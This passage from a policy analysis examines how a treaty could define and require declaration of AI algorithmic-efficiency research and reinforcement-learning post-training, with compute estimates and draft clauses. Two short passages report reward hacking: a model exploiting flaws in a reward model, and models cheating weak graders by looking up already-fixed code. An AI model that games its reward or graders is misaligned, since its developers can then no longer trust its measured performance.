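The clause should have good *durability* as grids come to require less compute, since it sets no minimum for the study. It would work poorly if developers stopped running distinct studies and instead had software choose each small run in response to the last, in a process that never really ends. A laboratory could still report how much compute it used, but would find it harder to say where one study stops and the next begins.

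## Research on algorithmic efficiency

Scaling-law studies help a developer divide up its compute, while research on algorithmic efficiency reduces the compute it needs, through new network designs, better rules for adjusting parameters, cleaner training text or faster code. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured efficiency gains as the fall over time in the compute needed to match an earlier result. They found that by 2019 a developer could train a network to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with 44 times fewer operations.

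Gains in algorithmic efficiency are one reason fixed compute thresholds go out of date, so a treaty body would want to know about this research. But much of it uses only a few chips, often at institutions that have never trained a frontier model.

### The compute-equivalent gain

The standard measure of a new method is its compute-equivalent gain, which Gundlach and colleagues define formally. Suppose that training with an old method on C FLOP reaches a certain loss, and a new method reaches the same loss with less. The gain is:

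f(C) = C ÷ (FLOP the new method needs for the same loss)

Suppose the 7-billion-parameter model from the web-filter example reaches a certain loss after 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. With a new optimizer (the rule that turns measured errors into changes to the parameters), it reaches the same loss after 6.0 × 10^22 FLOP. The gain is 8.4 ÷ 6.0 = 1.4, and the new optimizer saves roughly $30,000 to $130,000 on Denain and Wu's cost assumptions. If the same gain held for Llama 3's final run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, it would save about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the EU's notification threshold. If the gain shrank to 1.1 at that size, it would save about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

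The definition uses f(C) rather than a single number because a gain can change with scale. The gain also depends on which old method researchers choose for comparison and how they measure performance. "Method" covers everything except compute, so a better web filter and a better optimizer both count.

### Estimates of yearly progress

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), the usual starting point, estimates from hundreds of past language models that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still cites a 2024 study for its range of two- to sixfold.

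Newer estimates disagree widely, partly because they use different evidence. *The Price of Progress* (2025) starts from what customers pay to run models, then removes the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) look for models that matched earlier ones with less compute. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho reviews the evidence and gives his best guess.

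Two other studies use small models. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) analyses the records of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combines published training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with text collections from the same years.

| Source | Yearly fall in required compute | What it measures |
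|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | about 3-fold | Pretraining of past language models |
| *The Price of Progress* | about 3-fold | Prices of running open models |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | about 10-fold (range 2 to 400) | Models that matched earlier ones |
| MIRI | about 60-fold | Least compute yet used for each capability level |
| Epoch AI | about 10-fold (80% interval 2 to 50) | Best guess, including post-training |
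| Gundlach and colleagues | about 2.1-fold | Small experiments extrapolated to 2023 budgets |
| Gundlach | about 1.6-fold | Contest with a small model and fixed data |
| Patel and Han | about 1.6-fold | Runs of up to 10^19 FLOP, including better data |

The high estimates count as software progress anything that helps a later model match an earlier one, and they are based on few models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, a year of progress would cut the compute requirement by a factor of 5^12, or 244 million, which is implausible. Ho concedes that the 2024 estimate treated every laboratory's software as equally good at any given time, and that correcting this could make the estimated growth up to nine times slower. The low estimates may leave out improvements that only help large models.

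Patel and Han found that between 2019 and 2025, better data gave a 12-fold efficiency gain and better model recipes a 3.7-fold one. Their yearly figure implies a combined gain of about 15-fold, rather than the 44-fold that comes from multiplying the two. They tested the models mostly on easy multiple-choice questions, and they suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models. Even so, a definition that covered network designs and optimizers but left out work on training text could miss the larger part of the gain.

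### The compute behind 36 innovations

A yearly rate for the whole field does not show how large a single project has to be. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) investigated project size by tracing the pretraining methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, whose developers published unusually full accounts. Barnett listed 36 innovations, some of which the two models had inherited from their predecessors.

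For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total compute used to train all the models in the original paper. He included ablations, in which researchers remove or replace one component to see how much it contributes. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips. Some figures came from the papers' authors, and some papers gave too little detail for an estimate. The table converts his hardware figures to H100-equivalents.

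| Innovation | What it does | FLOP in the original work | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | Network design behind most current language models | 4.0 × 10^19 | 0.09 |
| AdamW (2017) | Optimizer | 1.8 × 10^19 | 0.3 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Faster attention, the step that relates tokens to one another | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.6 |
| LLM.int8() (2022) | Stores and multiplies numbers in 8 bits | 1.4 × 10^21 | 1.3 |
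| PTD-P (2021) | Spreads training over many chips | Negligible | 485 |
| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Trains the model to predict several tokens at once | 3.9 × 10^23 | Not known |

About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, and about half with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) puts the midpoint for compute at about 10^21 FLOP and calls clusters of eight H100s "effectively undetectable". None of the 36 reached 10^24 FLOP, the pretraining clause's threshold for a single run, even when all the experiments in a paper are added together. Seven of the innovations, including AdamW and FlashAttention, came from academic groups.

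Nine of the innovations, a quarter of the total, needed a negligible number of FLOP. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so researchers can check them in a few training steps without fully training a model. Some still need hundreds of chips at once, because they are designed to make that many chips work together.

Excluding cases with negligible requirements, the compute used to develop an algorithmic innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), and the speed of the hardware used grew about 2.1-fold. Computing performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips don't explain the growth. If both trends continued, the median innovation in 2028 would require about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s.

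Barnett's totals understate the compute researchers used, because they leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and the earlier work that each paper built on. They may also overstate how much was needed, since a laboratory with plenty of chips has little reason to limit its use of them. The list excludes post-training and anything that closed laboratories did not publish. Developers also tend to cite their own work, and DeepSeek developed 5 of the 17 innovations listed for DeepSeek-V3. This may exaggerate the growth in compute, since company papers are among the newest and most compute-intensive in the list.

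### Gains that grow with scale

Barnett measured what a discovery costs, but not how much it helps. Gundlach and colleagues began with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, changed one component at a time, and compared the compute needed to reach a fixed loss. Most changes gave less than a twofold gain:

- Moving the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range, gave 1.87.
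- Replacing an older optimizer called SGD with AdamW gave 1.67.
- Encoding the order of words in a newer way gave 1.44.
- Changing the activation function, a simple formula applied throughout the network, gave 1.17.
- Different learning-rate schedules made almost no difference.

These gains also overlapped. The baseline was an LSTM, a network design common in language modelling before the transformer. Multiplying the gains from each later improvement predicted a 21.7-fold increase in efficiency, but the modern transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM.

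The team then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformer. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. Extended to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the team's figure for 2023 budgets, the results imply a 352-fold gain from the switch to early transformers. The Chinchilla correction added 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold:

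352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

The switch to transformers and the Chinchilla correction both matter more at larger scales. Together they account for 88 per cent of the total gain, measured logarithmically because the gains multiply. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) describes how an old discovery can look like a stream of new ones, because its advantage over the method it replaced grows as developers add compute.

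The 3,400-fold total is sensitive to assumptions because it extrapolates by about five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two designs' scaling exponents by 25 per cent, the total ranged from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. Ho objects that they ran small experiments and took their figures for data improvements from other studies. He also thinks better data more likely explains recent progress, since models improved in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute. The finding that some methods gain much more at scale is better supported than the total, and a definition needs only that finding.

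The original transformer experiments ran on eight chips that together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. An official reading the project description in 2017 would have seen a modest study of machine translation. Most of the benefit came later, to companies that could afford far larger training runs.

### Muon, from a contest to Kimi K2

Muon, a more recent optimizer, progressed publicly from a hobbyist contest to training a trillion-parameter model. AdamW adjusts each parameter according to that parameter's recent history. Muon treats a layer's parameters as a matrix, averages the recent updates to the whole matrix, then evens out the result so that a few directions don't dominate.

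Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Muon*. They developed it in the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest that Gundlach analysed, in which entrants train a model of about 124 million parameters to a fixed loss on eight H100s. The starting program took 45 minutes in early 2024, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. Eight H100s can perform at most 2.1 × 10^19 FLOP in that time, which costs $9 to $18. Muon improved the speed record by a factor of 1.35.

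In February 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published what it called, in *Moonlight-A3B*, the first scaling up of Muon. Its Moonlight model had 16 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token, and trained on 5.7 trillion tokens. Training took about 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual formula. *MeqMuon* (2026) recounts that Moonshot first had to modify Muon by adding weight decay, which stops parameters from growing too large, and matching the size of Muon's updates to AdamW's. Moonshot reported that Muon was twice as sample-efficient as Adam, AdamW's predecessor.

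Kimi K2 followed in July 2025, with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, or 140,000 times the compute of the speedrun's starting program. Muon was prone to instability, so Moonshot added a step called QK-Clip, which limits certain values in the attention calculation. The whole run finished without a sudden jump in loss. Moonshot used clusters of Nvidia H800s, according to an overview also titled *Kimi K2*.

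DeepSeek-V4 also uses Muon, and the blogger varunneal says that GLM 4.5, another Chinese model, does too. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) lists the pretraining optimizers of 28 top-scoring models, and every one that a developer has disclosed is a variant of Adam, AdamW or Muon.

The pretraining clause would have required an individual declaration only for Kimi K2. An earlier declaration would have needed a definition that covered Moonlight or the contest itself.

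### Four ways to define the category

A treaty could define efficiency research by its purpose, the gain it achieves, the techniques it studies or the scale at which a developer tests the result. This section compares these options using two real papers, Muon and FlashAttention, and two hypothetical projects. In the first hypothetical, a phone maker stores a model's numbers in fewer bits so that the model fits on a phone. In the second, a chip company improves its compiler, the program that turns a model's code into instructions for the chip.

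| Definition | Muon | FlashAttention | Phone compression | Chip compiler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended for training frontier models | Unclear | Unclear | No | Unclear |
| Cuts training FLOP by a factor of at least 1.3 | Depends on the test | No | No | No |
| Concerns optimizers, attention, number formats or compilers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tested in training that uses more than 10^23 FLOP | Not before Moonlight | Not in the original paper | No | Only if a developer tries it at that scale |

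A definition based on *purpose* comes closest to the IAEA's approach, and it works well inside a frontier laboratory, where most pretraining research serves the next model. Purpose is harder to establish elsewhere. One official could say that Muon's inventors wanted to train a tiny model quickly, and another could reply that people don't design language-model optimizers just for that. FlashAttention speeds up both small and large models, and a compiler team may not know what its customers train.

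The phone project is easy to classify because its purpose is to run a finished model, but methods can move between fields. LLM.int8() came from research on running large models with less memory, and Barnett lists it among the innovations behind DeepSeek-V3. Barnett also lists warp specialization, a way to divide work within a graphics chip. Researchers published it in 2014, three years before the transformer, when no honest declarant would have called it frontier AI research.

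Measurements of the same algorithm's gain can differ widely, as research on the Muon optimizer shows, so a threshold for measured gain is less objective than it looks. Jordan and colleagues reported over 30 per cent better sample efficiency. *Muon* (2025) found that the optimizer needs 48 to 52 per cent of AdamW's FLOP and that its advantage grows slightly with model size. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned AdamW and ten rival optimizers with equal care and found that Muon's advantage shrank as models grew, from 1.4 times at 100 million parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. They also found that correcting the learning rate in a popular AdamW baseline made training up to twice as fast, so many of the claimed gains came from comparisons with a badly tuned baseline.

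Which optimizer is more efficient can also depend on whether efficiency is measured in FLOP or time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares the optimizers by time and finds AdamW ahead on language, because the reference version of Muon's own calculations took over half of the training time. That benchmark excludes large clusters, where a better implementation might reverse the result. FlashAttention, by contrast, saves time without reducing FLOP. Barnett classifies 13 of the 36 innovations he examines as more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics, and a test based on training FLOP would leave out most of them.

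Even if the parties agreed on a unit, they would still have to choose what to compare each gain against. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that use only part of the network for each token. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows about 63 per cent a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold. A laboratory that didn't want to declare a project could choose the comparison that kept its gain below the threshold. Laboratories also wouldn't know the gain until they had done much of the research.

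A list of techniques would give consistent answers, since anyone can see that Muon is an optimizer. But it would also cover a lot of ordinary work, including all four projects in the table and the entire benchmark study that Wen and colleagues ran at Stanford on chips equivalent to about 12 H100s. The list could also miss important techniques. One written in 2016 might have named improvements to LSTMs and missed the transformer, and one written today might omit data filtering, because few people think of a web filter as an algorithm.

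### Declaring only tests at scale

Under the last option, states would declare only the tests that establish whether a discovery works at scale, because they can't declare every small discovery. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good in small experiments and fail in large ones. Scher argues that researchers who want to advance the frontier therefore need more compute, which makes them easier to detect. This is a good argument for the option, and the results of Gundlach and colleagues support it, because a method whose advantage grows with scale may look unremarkable in a small test.

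A rule could cover any test of a new training method that used more than 10^23 FLOP. Moonlight would only just qualify. At Denain and Wu's prices, that much compute costs about $120,000 to $560,000, and a university cluster with 16 H100s would take about 7 to 16 months to supply it. Spillover would be fairly low, and declarants could settle most doubts about whether a test is covered by counting FLOP.

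However, the word "new" would exclude very little. Nearly every large training run includes something its developer hasn't tried at that size, even if only a different mix of text. The 2025 pathogen order had the same weakness. It would be simpler to lower the pretraining clause's threshold from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP and have each entry name the kind of change under test, such as "optimizer" or "data selection". Companies would probably ask the treaty body to keep even that label confidential.

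Only 7 of Barnett's 36 innovations used more than 10^23 FLOP in their original papers. The rule would do better on recent work, since 5 of the 8 innovations from 2024 exceeded that amount. It would still have missed the first experiments on the transformer, AdamW and FlashAttention. A state would have declared these methods only when a developer with a large cluster adopted them.

For published methods, the delay does little harm, because the treaty body can read the papers, just as the IAEA reads scientific literature. The delay matters more for unpublished work. A laboratory could search for better optimizers on small models for years, and its state's declarations would show only a slightly larger annual total. It could also delay the large test by training models of several sizes below the threshold and extrapolating to larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues did their final experiments in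 three days on eight V100s, an older Nvidia chip. Their wide range of results shows the risk of relying on such small runs, but a laboratory could do much larger runs and still remain under 10^23 FLOP.

A FLOP threshold would miss methods for coordinating chips for a different reason. PTD-P needed the equivalent of 485 H100s but negligible FLOP, so no such threshold would cover it. Research on training across separate sites could raise the same problem. The treaty could also limit the number of chips used in a test, but that limit would apply to routine checks of any large cluster before it goes into service.

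Automation could increase the share of progress that comes from small runs. Prime Intellect, an AI company, let AI agents compete in the NanoGPT speedrun and released logs from about 10,000 runs. The agents were very good at searching for optimizer settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to invent new methods and relied on records set by humans to keep improving. If later agents overcome that weakness, a laboratory could make many more discoveries without a large-scale test of each one. It could use them all in its next frontier model, whose training run would be the first event its state had to declare.

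Lowering the threshold again would not solve this. At 10^21 FLOP, the rule would cover half of Barnett's innovations, but a university with 16 H100s running at full speed can do that much computation in less than a day.

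## Reinforcement learning for reasoning

A declaration system that covered only pretraining would miss much of the recent progress in frontier models. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a combined measure of capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

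In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that laboratories use pretraining loss to set common limits on their models. Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan gave the example of GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss than o3 but was less capable, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also expects such a limit to push work into reinforcement learning. A declaration rule gives laboratories less reason to shift their work than a limit does, but a laboratory that valued secrecy might still prefer the stage it didn't have to report.

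### How a model learns from checked answers

In this kind of post-training, a model practises on problems whose answers a program can check. The Chinese developer DeepSeek gave an unusually full account of the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which *Nature* later published. Its experimental model R1-Zero started as the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V3 and went through the following cycle 10,400 times:

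1. The system selects 32 questions, for example in mathematics or programming.
2. The model writes 16 answers to each question, including its reasoning.
3. A program scores every answer. In mathematics it compares the result with the known solution, and in programming it runs the code on a set of tests.
4. The training algorithm compares each score with the other 15 for the same question.
5. An update to the parameters makes the above-average answers more likely and the below-average ones less likely.

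The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), calculates what researchers call the advantage of each answer:

advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. (DeepSeek also gave points for format, which this example ignores.)

| Correct answers out of 16 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
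|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.24 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

A rare success has a large effect on the model. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time. GRPO also limits how far one update can change the model and penalises it for drifting too far from a reference copy.

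R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers during training. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, although DeepSeek gave it no worked solutions to imitate.

### Robots, games and preferences

Reinforcement learning is much older than language models. A robot can learn to walk by trying out movements in a simulator, and DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games entirely by playing against itself. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that learning from scratch this way wouldn't yet work for a language model, because an untrained model has too many possible outputs and would almost never produce a correct one. Developers therefore start with a pretrained model.

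Training on preferences also starts with a pretrained model, but the scores usually come from a second model, called the reward model. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. This suits qualities such as tone and helpfulness, which have no answer key. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, therefore treats preference training as a separate method from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

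However, a single training run can combine the two. The finished R1 model went through two stages of reinforcement learning, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that DeepSeek added preference rewards only in the later one. DeepSeek used them for just the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps because longer use led the model to exploit flaws in the reward model, a problem known as reward hacking. The 66,000 training pairs came from DeepSeek-V3's judgments of the answers rather than directly from people's preferences.

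### From university experiments to DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours. R1 took about 80 more hours on the same number of chips, and preparing the fine-tuning data took another 5,000 chip-hours. The company puts the total at 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per chip-hour. That total excludes the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier experiments on a smaller model that encouraged DeepSeek to scale up.

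Two research projects show how much the scale varies. For *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 hours on GB200 chips, each about two and a half times as fast as an H100. They tested design choices in short runs, extended the stable ones and fitted curves to predict the results of longer training. The experiments in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) took about 61,000 H100-hours in all, including a main set of 324 runs that averaged about 100 hours each.

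| Work | Chip-hours | H100-equivalent hours |
|---|---|---|
| *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, average run in the main set | 100 | 100 |
| *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, all experiments | 61,000 | 61,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | 101,000 |
| Khatri and colleagues, largest run | 100,000 | 250,000 |
| Khatri and colleagues, all experiments | over 400,000 | over 1 million |

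The largest run by Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, used about two and a half times as much hardware time as R1-Zero. The model it trained had only 8 billion parameters and was far from the frontier.

University groups can study the same method on far smaller models. Shen and colleagues pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, using at most 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP for each, and then applied GRPO to chess puzzles. Their method is almost the same as DeepSeek's, but reinforcement learning on their 20-million-parameter model took thousands of times less compute than on R1-Zero.

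DeepSeek's own run was also small compared with the pretraining before it. Khatri and colleagues put it at 3.75 per cent of the pretraining compute, measured in chip-hours. Its share of FLOP was smaller still, because chips do less useful arithmetic while a model is generating answers. Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning achieves 5 to 20 per cent of a chip's peak speed, which would mean R1-Zero took about 2 × 10^22 to 7 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.6 to 2.4 per cent of DeepSeek-V3's total. If another company had done this work on DeepSeek-V3, it would have used far less than the one-third of original compute at which the EU treats a modifier as a new provider.

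### Frontier spending in 2026

No frontier laboratory has published the share of its 2026 compute that goes to reinforcement learning, but the available evidence suggests that laboratories now use far more compute for it than they did for the first reasoning models. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much for o3 as for o1, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. Kourabi and Patel (2026), who write the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, think major capability gains are coming from further increases. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that the coding-tool company Cursor disclosed using more compute for reinforcement learning on its model Composer 1.5 than for pretraining the base model. Digital Applied is a marketing firm reporting second-hand, and Cursor's specialised coding model may not be typical.

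Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, adds that McCandlish confirmed this total includes reinforcement learning. The figure is therefore only an upper limit on reinforcement learning compute, which could have been 5 per cent or 60 per cent of the total.

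There are reasons to expect reinforcement learning to take a growing share of compute. In the chess experiments, the optimal share for reinforcement learning rose with total compute, from 5 to 32 per cent for the 20-million-parameter model. Longer tasks also increase the compute the method needs. An agent may generate over a million tokens on a difficult task and then receive only a pass or fail mark. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* calculates that this gives the model less than one bit of information per million tokens. Epoch AI warns, however, that there is little public data on how reinforcement learning scales, and thinks it has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3.

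### Choosing a criterion

A definition of reinforcement learning for reasoning could depend on how the model is scored, what the tasks are about, how capable the starting model is, or how much compute the training uses. Depending on the criterion, it might cover or exclude a frontier laboratory training a coding agent to fix bugs, a university teaching a small open model to solve mathematics problems, a team training a model to write proofs that a program can check line by line, or a logistics company training a warehouse robot to lift boxes in a simulator.

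| Criterion | Coding agent | University model | Theorem prover | Warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic scoring | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tasks in mathematics or programming | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Starting model pretrained with over 10^24 FLOP | Yes | No | Depends on the model | Usually not |
| Over 50,000 H100-equivalent hours of reinforcement learning | Yes | No | Depends on the budget | Rarely |

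*Automatic scoring* applies to all four, including the robot, since its simulator can measure whether a box reached the shelf. Limiting the definition to language models would exclude the robot but would not settle the harder question of which kinds of automatic scoring to include. A reward model that predicts preferences is also an automatic scorer, and many laboratories have a language model grade answers against a written rubric, which one official could call checking and another preference training. A treaty can avoid the dispute by covering any training in which a model learns from its own scored attempts.

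The definition should also cover training on a model's own attempts when the developer selects them without assigning numerical scores. DeepSeek generated many answers, kept the good ones and fine-tuned the model on them as a step in making R1. A laboratory could do this repeatedly and honestly call it fine-tuning, although the model would still be learning from its own successes.

The subject of the training tasks is easy to identify but changes quickly. Developers trained early reasoning models mostly on mathematics and code, but now also use tasks involving spreadsheets, expense reports and customer databases. A treaty's list of subjects would have to grow until it covered most office work.

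The starting model matters because the same reinforcement learning does more for a stronger one. Shen and colleagues found that a model's pretraining loss predicted its performance after reinforcement learning, and that models pretrained on more text also improved faster. The pattern held for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text. Although that model is far smaller than a frontier model, the result supports paying less attention to reinforcement learning on weak models.

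Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it better at using those it already has. The chess experiments support both views. On easy puzzles, the training mainly strengthened moves that the model already preferred, while on hard ones it could bring out correct moves that had been almost absent (it also reinforced some wrong ones). Even if the training adds no new abilities, declaring only the pretrained model may not be enough, because a model that usually solves a problem on the first attempt is much more useful than one that occasionally does.

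Ranking models by compute alone would put the 8-billion-parameter model in the Meta study above R1-Zero in importance. Compute works better as a second filter, because it can exclude short experiments on strong models.

### Training environments and graders

An alternative is to declare the material a model practises on. For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people from AI laboratories and their suppliers. They describe an environment as the actions a model can take and the setting in which it takes them, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program. A task consists of an instruction and a grader. For example, the instruction might be to build a table from sales data, and the grader might be a program that compares the result with a reference solution.

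Environments have one clear advantage over algorithms as an object of declaration because they show what a laboratory wants its models to do. GRPO is the same formula whether a model is trained on school mathematics or computer intrusion. Algorithms are also public and easy to change. Khatri and colleagues built their preferred recipe entirely from existing methods, and found that many common adjustments affect how fast a model improves more than its final performance.

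Buying environments also leaves commercial records. A task usually costs $200 to $2,000, a simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. Graders matter for safety too, because a model can learn to cheat a weak one, for example by looking up a later version of the code that already contains the fix. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

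A rule that required states to declare every environment would produce an enormous list. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion spent entirely on tasks would buy between 500,000 and 5 million of them. Counting environments would be misleading, because a spreadsheet environment may hold hundreds of tasks while a coding environment often holds one. Mathematics problems often need no environment at all. Companies also use the same material to test finished models and to produce examples for fine-tuning, and Barber and Denain note that suppliers don't always know what their customers do with it. The government of a supplier's country might therefore be unable to tell whether a sale had to be declared.

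Purchase records may also become less useful as models write more of the tasks. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* reports spending about 3,500 chip-hours on generating environments and tasks, plus about $2,800 on access to commercial models. Laboratories are also producing more environments and tasks themselves, partly to keep their training priorities confidential.

A more practical rule would base the requirement to file a declaration on the training run and have the declaration describe the tasks by subject. A treaty body would learn much more from an entry such as "software engineering, 60,000 tasks; AI research, 4,000; computer security, 2,000" than from the name of an algorithm, and the entry would not reveal the tasks or graders.

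### Two conditions and open-weight models

The simplest combined definition would cover reinforcement learning on any language model whose pretraining exceeded a compute threshold. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would include the frontier coding agent and exclude the university's small model. Whether the definition covered the theorem prover would depend on its starting model, which its developers would know.

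Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, weaken this definition because some of them, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, are above the pretraining threshold. A student who used a rented cluster for one afternoon to improve Kimi K2's chess would meet both conditions. As developers release more models like these, most projects will be able to start with one, and the threshold will exclude fewer projects. The condition about agents in the 2025 pathogen order failed in the same way. Raising the threshold would help only until someone released a larger open-weight model.

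A model can also be more capable than its pretraining compute suggests. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on R1's outputs, and the compute used in their original pretraining is a poor guide to their reasoning ability.

Setting a minimum amount of reinforcement learning would exempt a student's afternoon project from declaration. Chip-hours are a better unit for this minimum than FLOP, because machines log them automatically and they include time spent waiting for a grader to run its tests. An outsider's FLOP estimate is uncertain by a factor of four, based on Epoch AI's utilisation range.

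The following clause is another illustration:

> Each Party shall declare every reinforcement learning run on its territory that the developer expects to use more than 50,000 H100-equivalent hours, if the starting model's pretraining used more than 10^24 FLOP. Reinforcement learning means training a language model on its own attempts at tasks after a person or program has scored or selected those attempts. The hours include time spent generating and scoring the attempts. Successive runs in which one developer continues to train the same model count as one run. If a developer and its affiliates use more than 200,000 H100-equivalent hours in a calendar year on other reinforcement learning, the Party shall declare the total and its main purposes in one entry. Each declaration of an individual run shall state the developer, location, dates, starting model, hours, and approximate number of tasks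 in each subject on a list that the treaty body publishes, but need not contain tasks, graders or parameters. The Party shall submit the declaration before the run begins, or within 14 days of learning that the run will exceed the threshold. The duty to declare predictive studies also applies to these runs. The treaty body shall publish an estimate of pretraining compute for any open-weight model whose developer has not disclosed it.

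Most honest declarants would classify a run the same way, since they would be checking a log of chip-hours and a published figure for the starting model. The warehouse robot falls outside the clause because its controller is not a language model, but a robot that follows plans written by one would be harder to classify. Laboratories might also disagree about which subject a task belongs to, especially when an agent writes software for an AI experiment, so the subject list would need worked examples.

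The clause would have required an individual entry for R1-Zero, which used twice the threshold for a single run. It would probably not have required one for the largest run in the study by Khatri and colleagues, because an 8-billion-parameter model reaches 10^24 FLOP only after about 21 trillion tokens of pretraining, but the annual total would have included that study. The main gap in coverage is a short run that teaches a strong model something dangerous. A laboratory could spend 10,000 hours training a frontier model on computer intrusion, and the state would report it only as part of a total, if at all.

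A university running 16 H100s continuously would take more than four months to reach the individual threshold, and a full year would give it only about 140,000 H100-hours, too few for the annual entry. *Spillover* would fall mainly on companies that adapt open-weight models. A start-up using 64 H100s to train Kimi K2 to do bookkeeping would have to declare the run if it lasted longer than about 33 days. That may be acceptable if the declaration is a short form, but the number of such companies could grow quickly. But Lambert says complete frontier post-training is becoming less accessible because of the resources it needs, so the largest runs should remain easy to distinguish from the rest.

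Cheaper hardware will let more ordinary projects reach the threshold of 50,000 chip-hours, while better methods will let a laboratory get the same improvement with fewer. Cutting the threshold automatically every two years, as in the pretraining clause, would correct for the better methods but make the rule cover even more routine work. A threshold that stays fixed until the parties change it is probably the better default, although, as with the nuclear annexes, they may never revise it.

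A change in training methods would threaten *durability* more. The clause assumes that a developer finishes most of its pretraining before reinforcement learning begins. Researchers have already started applying reinforcement learning to partly pretrained models, and *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) examines how early in pretraining this can be done. If developers began to alternate between the two, a model might pass 10^24 FLOP partway through its reinforcement learning. The treaty body would then have to decide whether the hours before that point count.

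## Distillation

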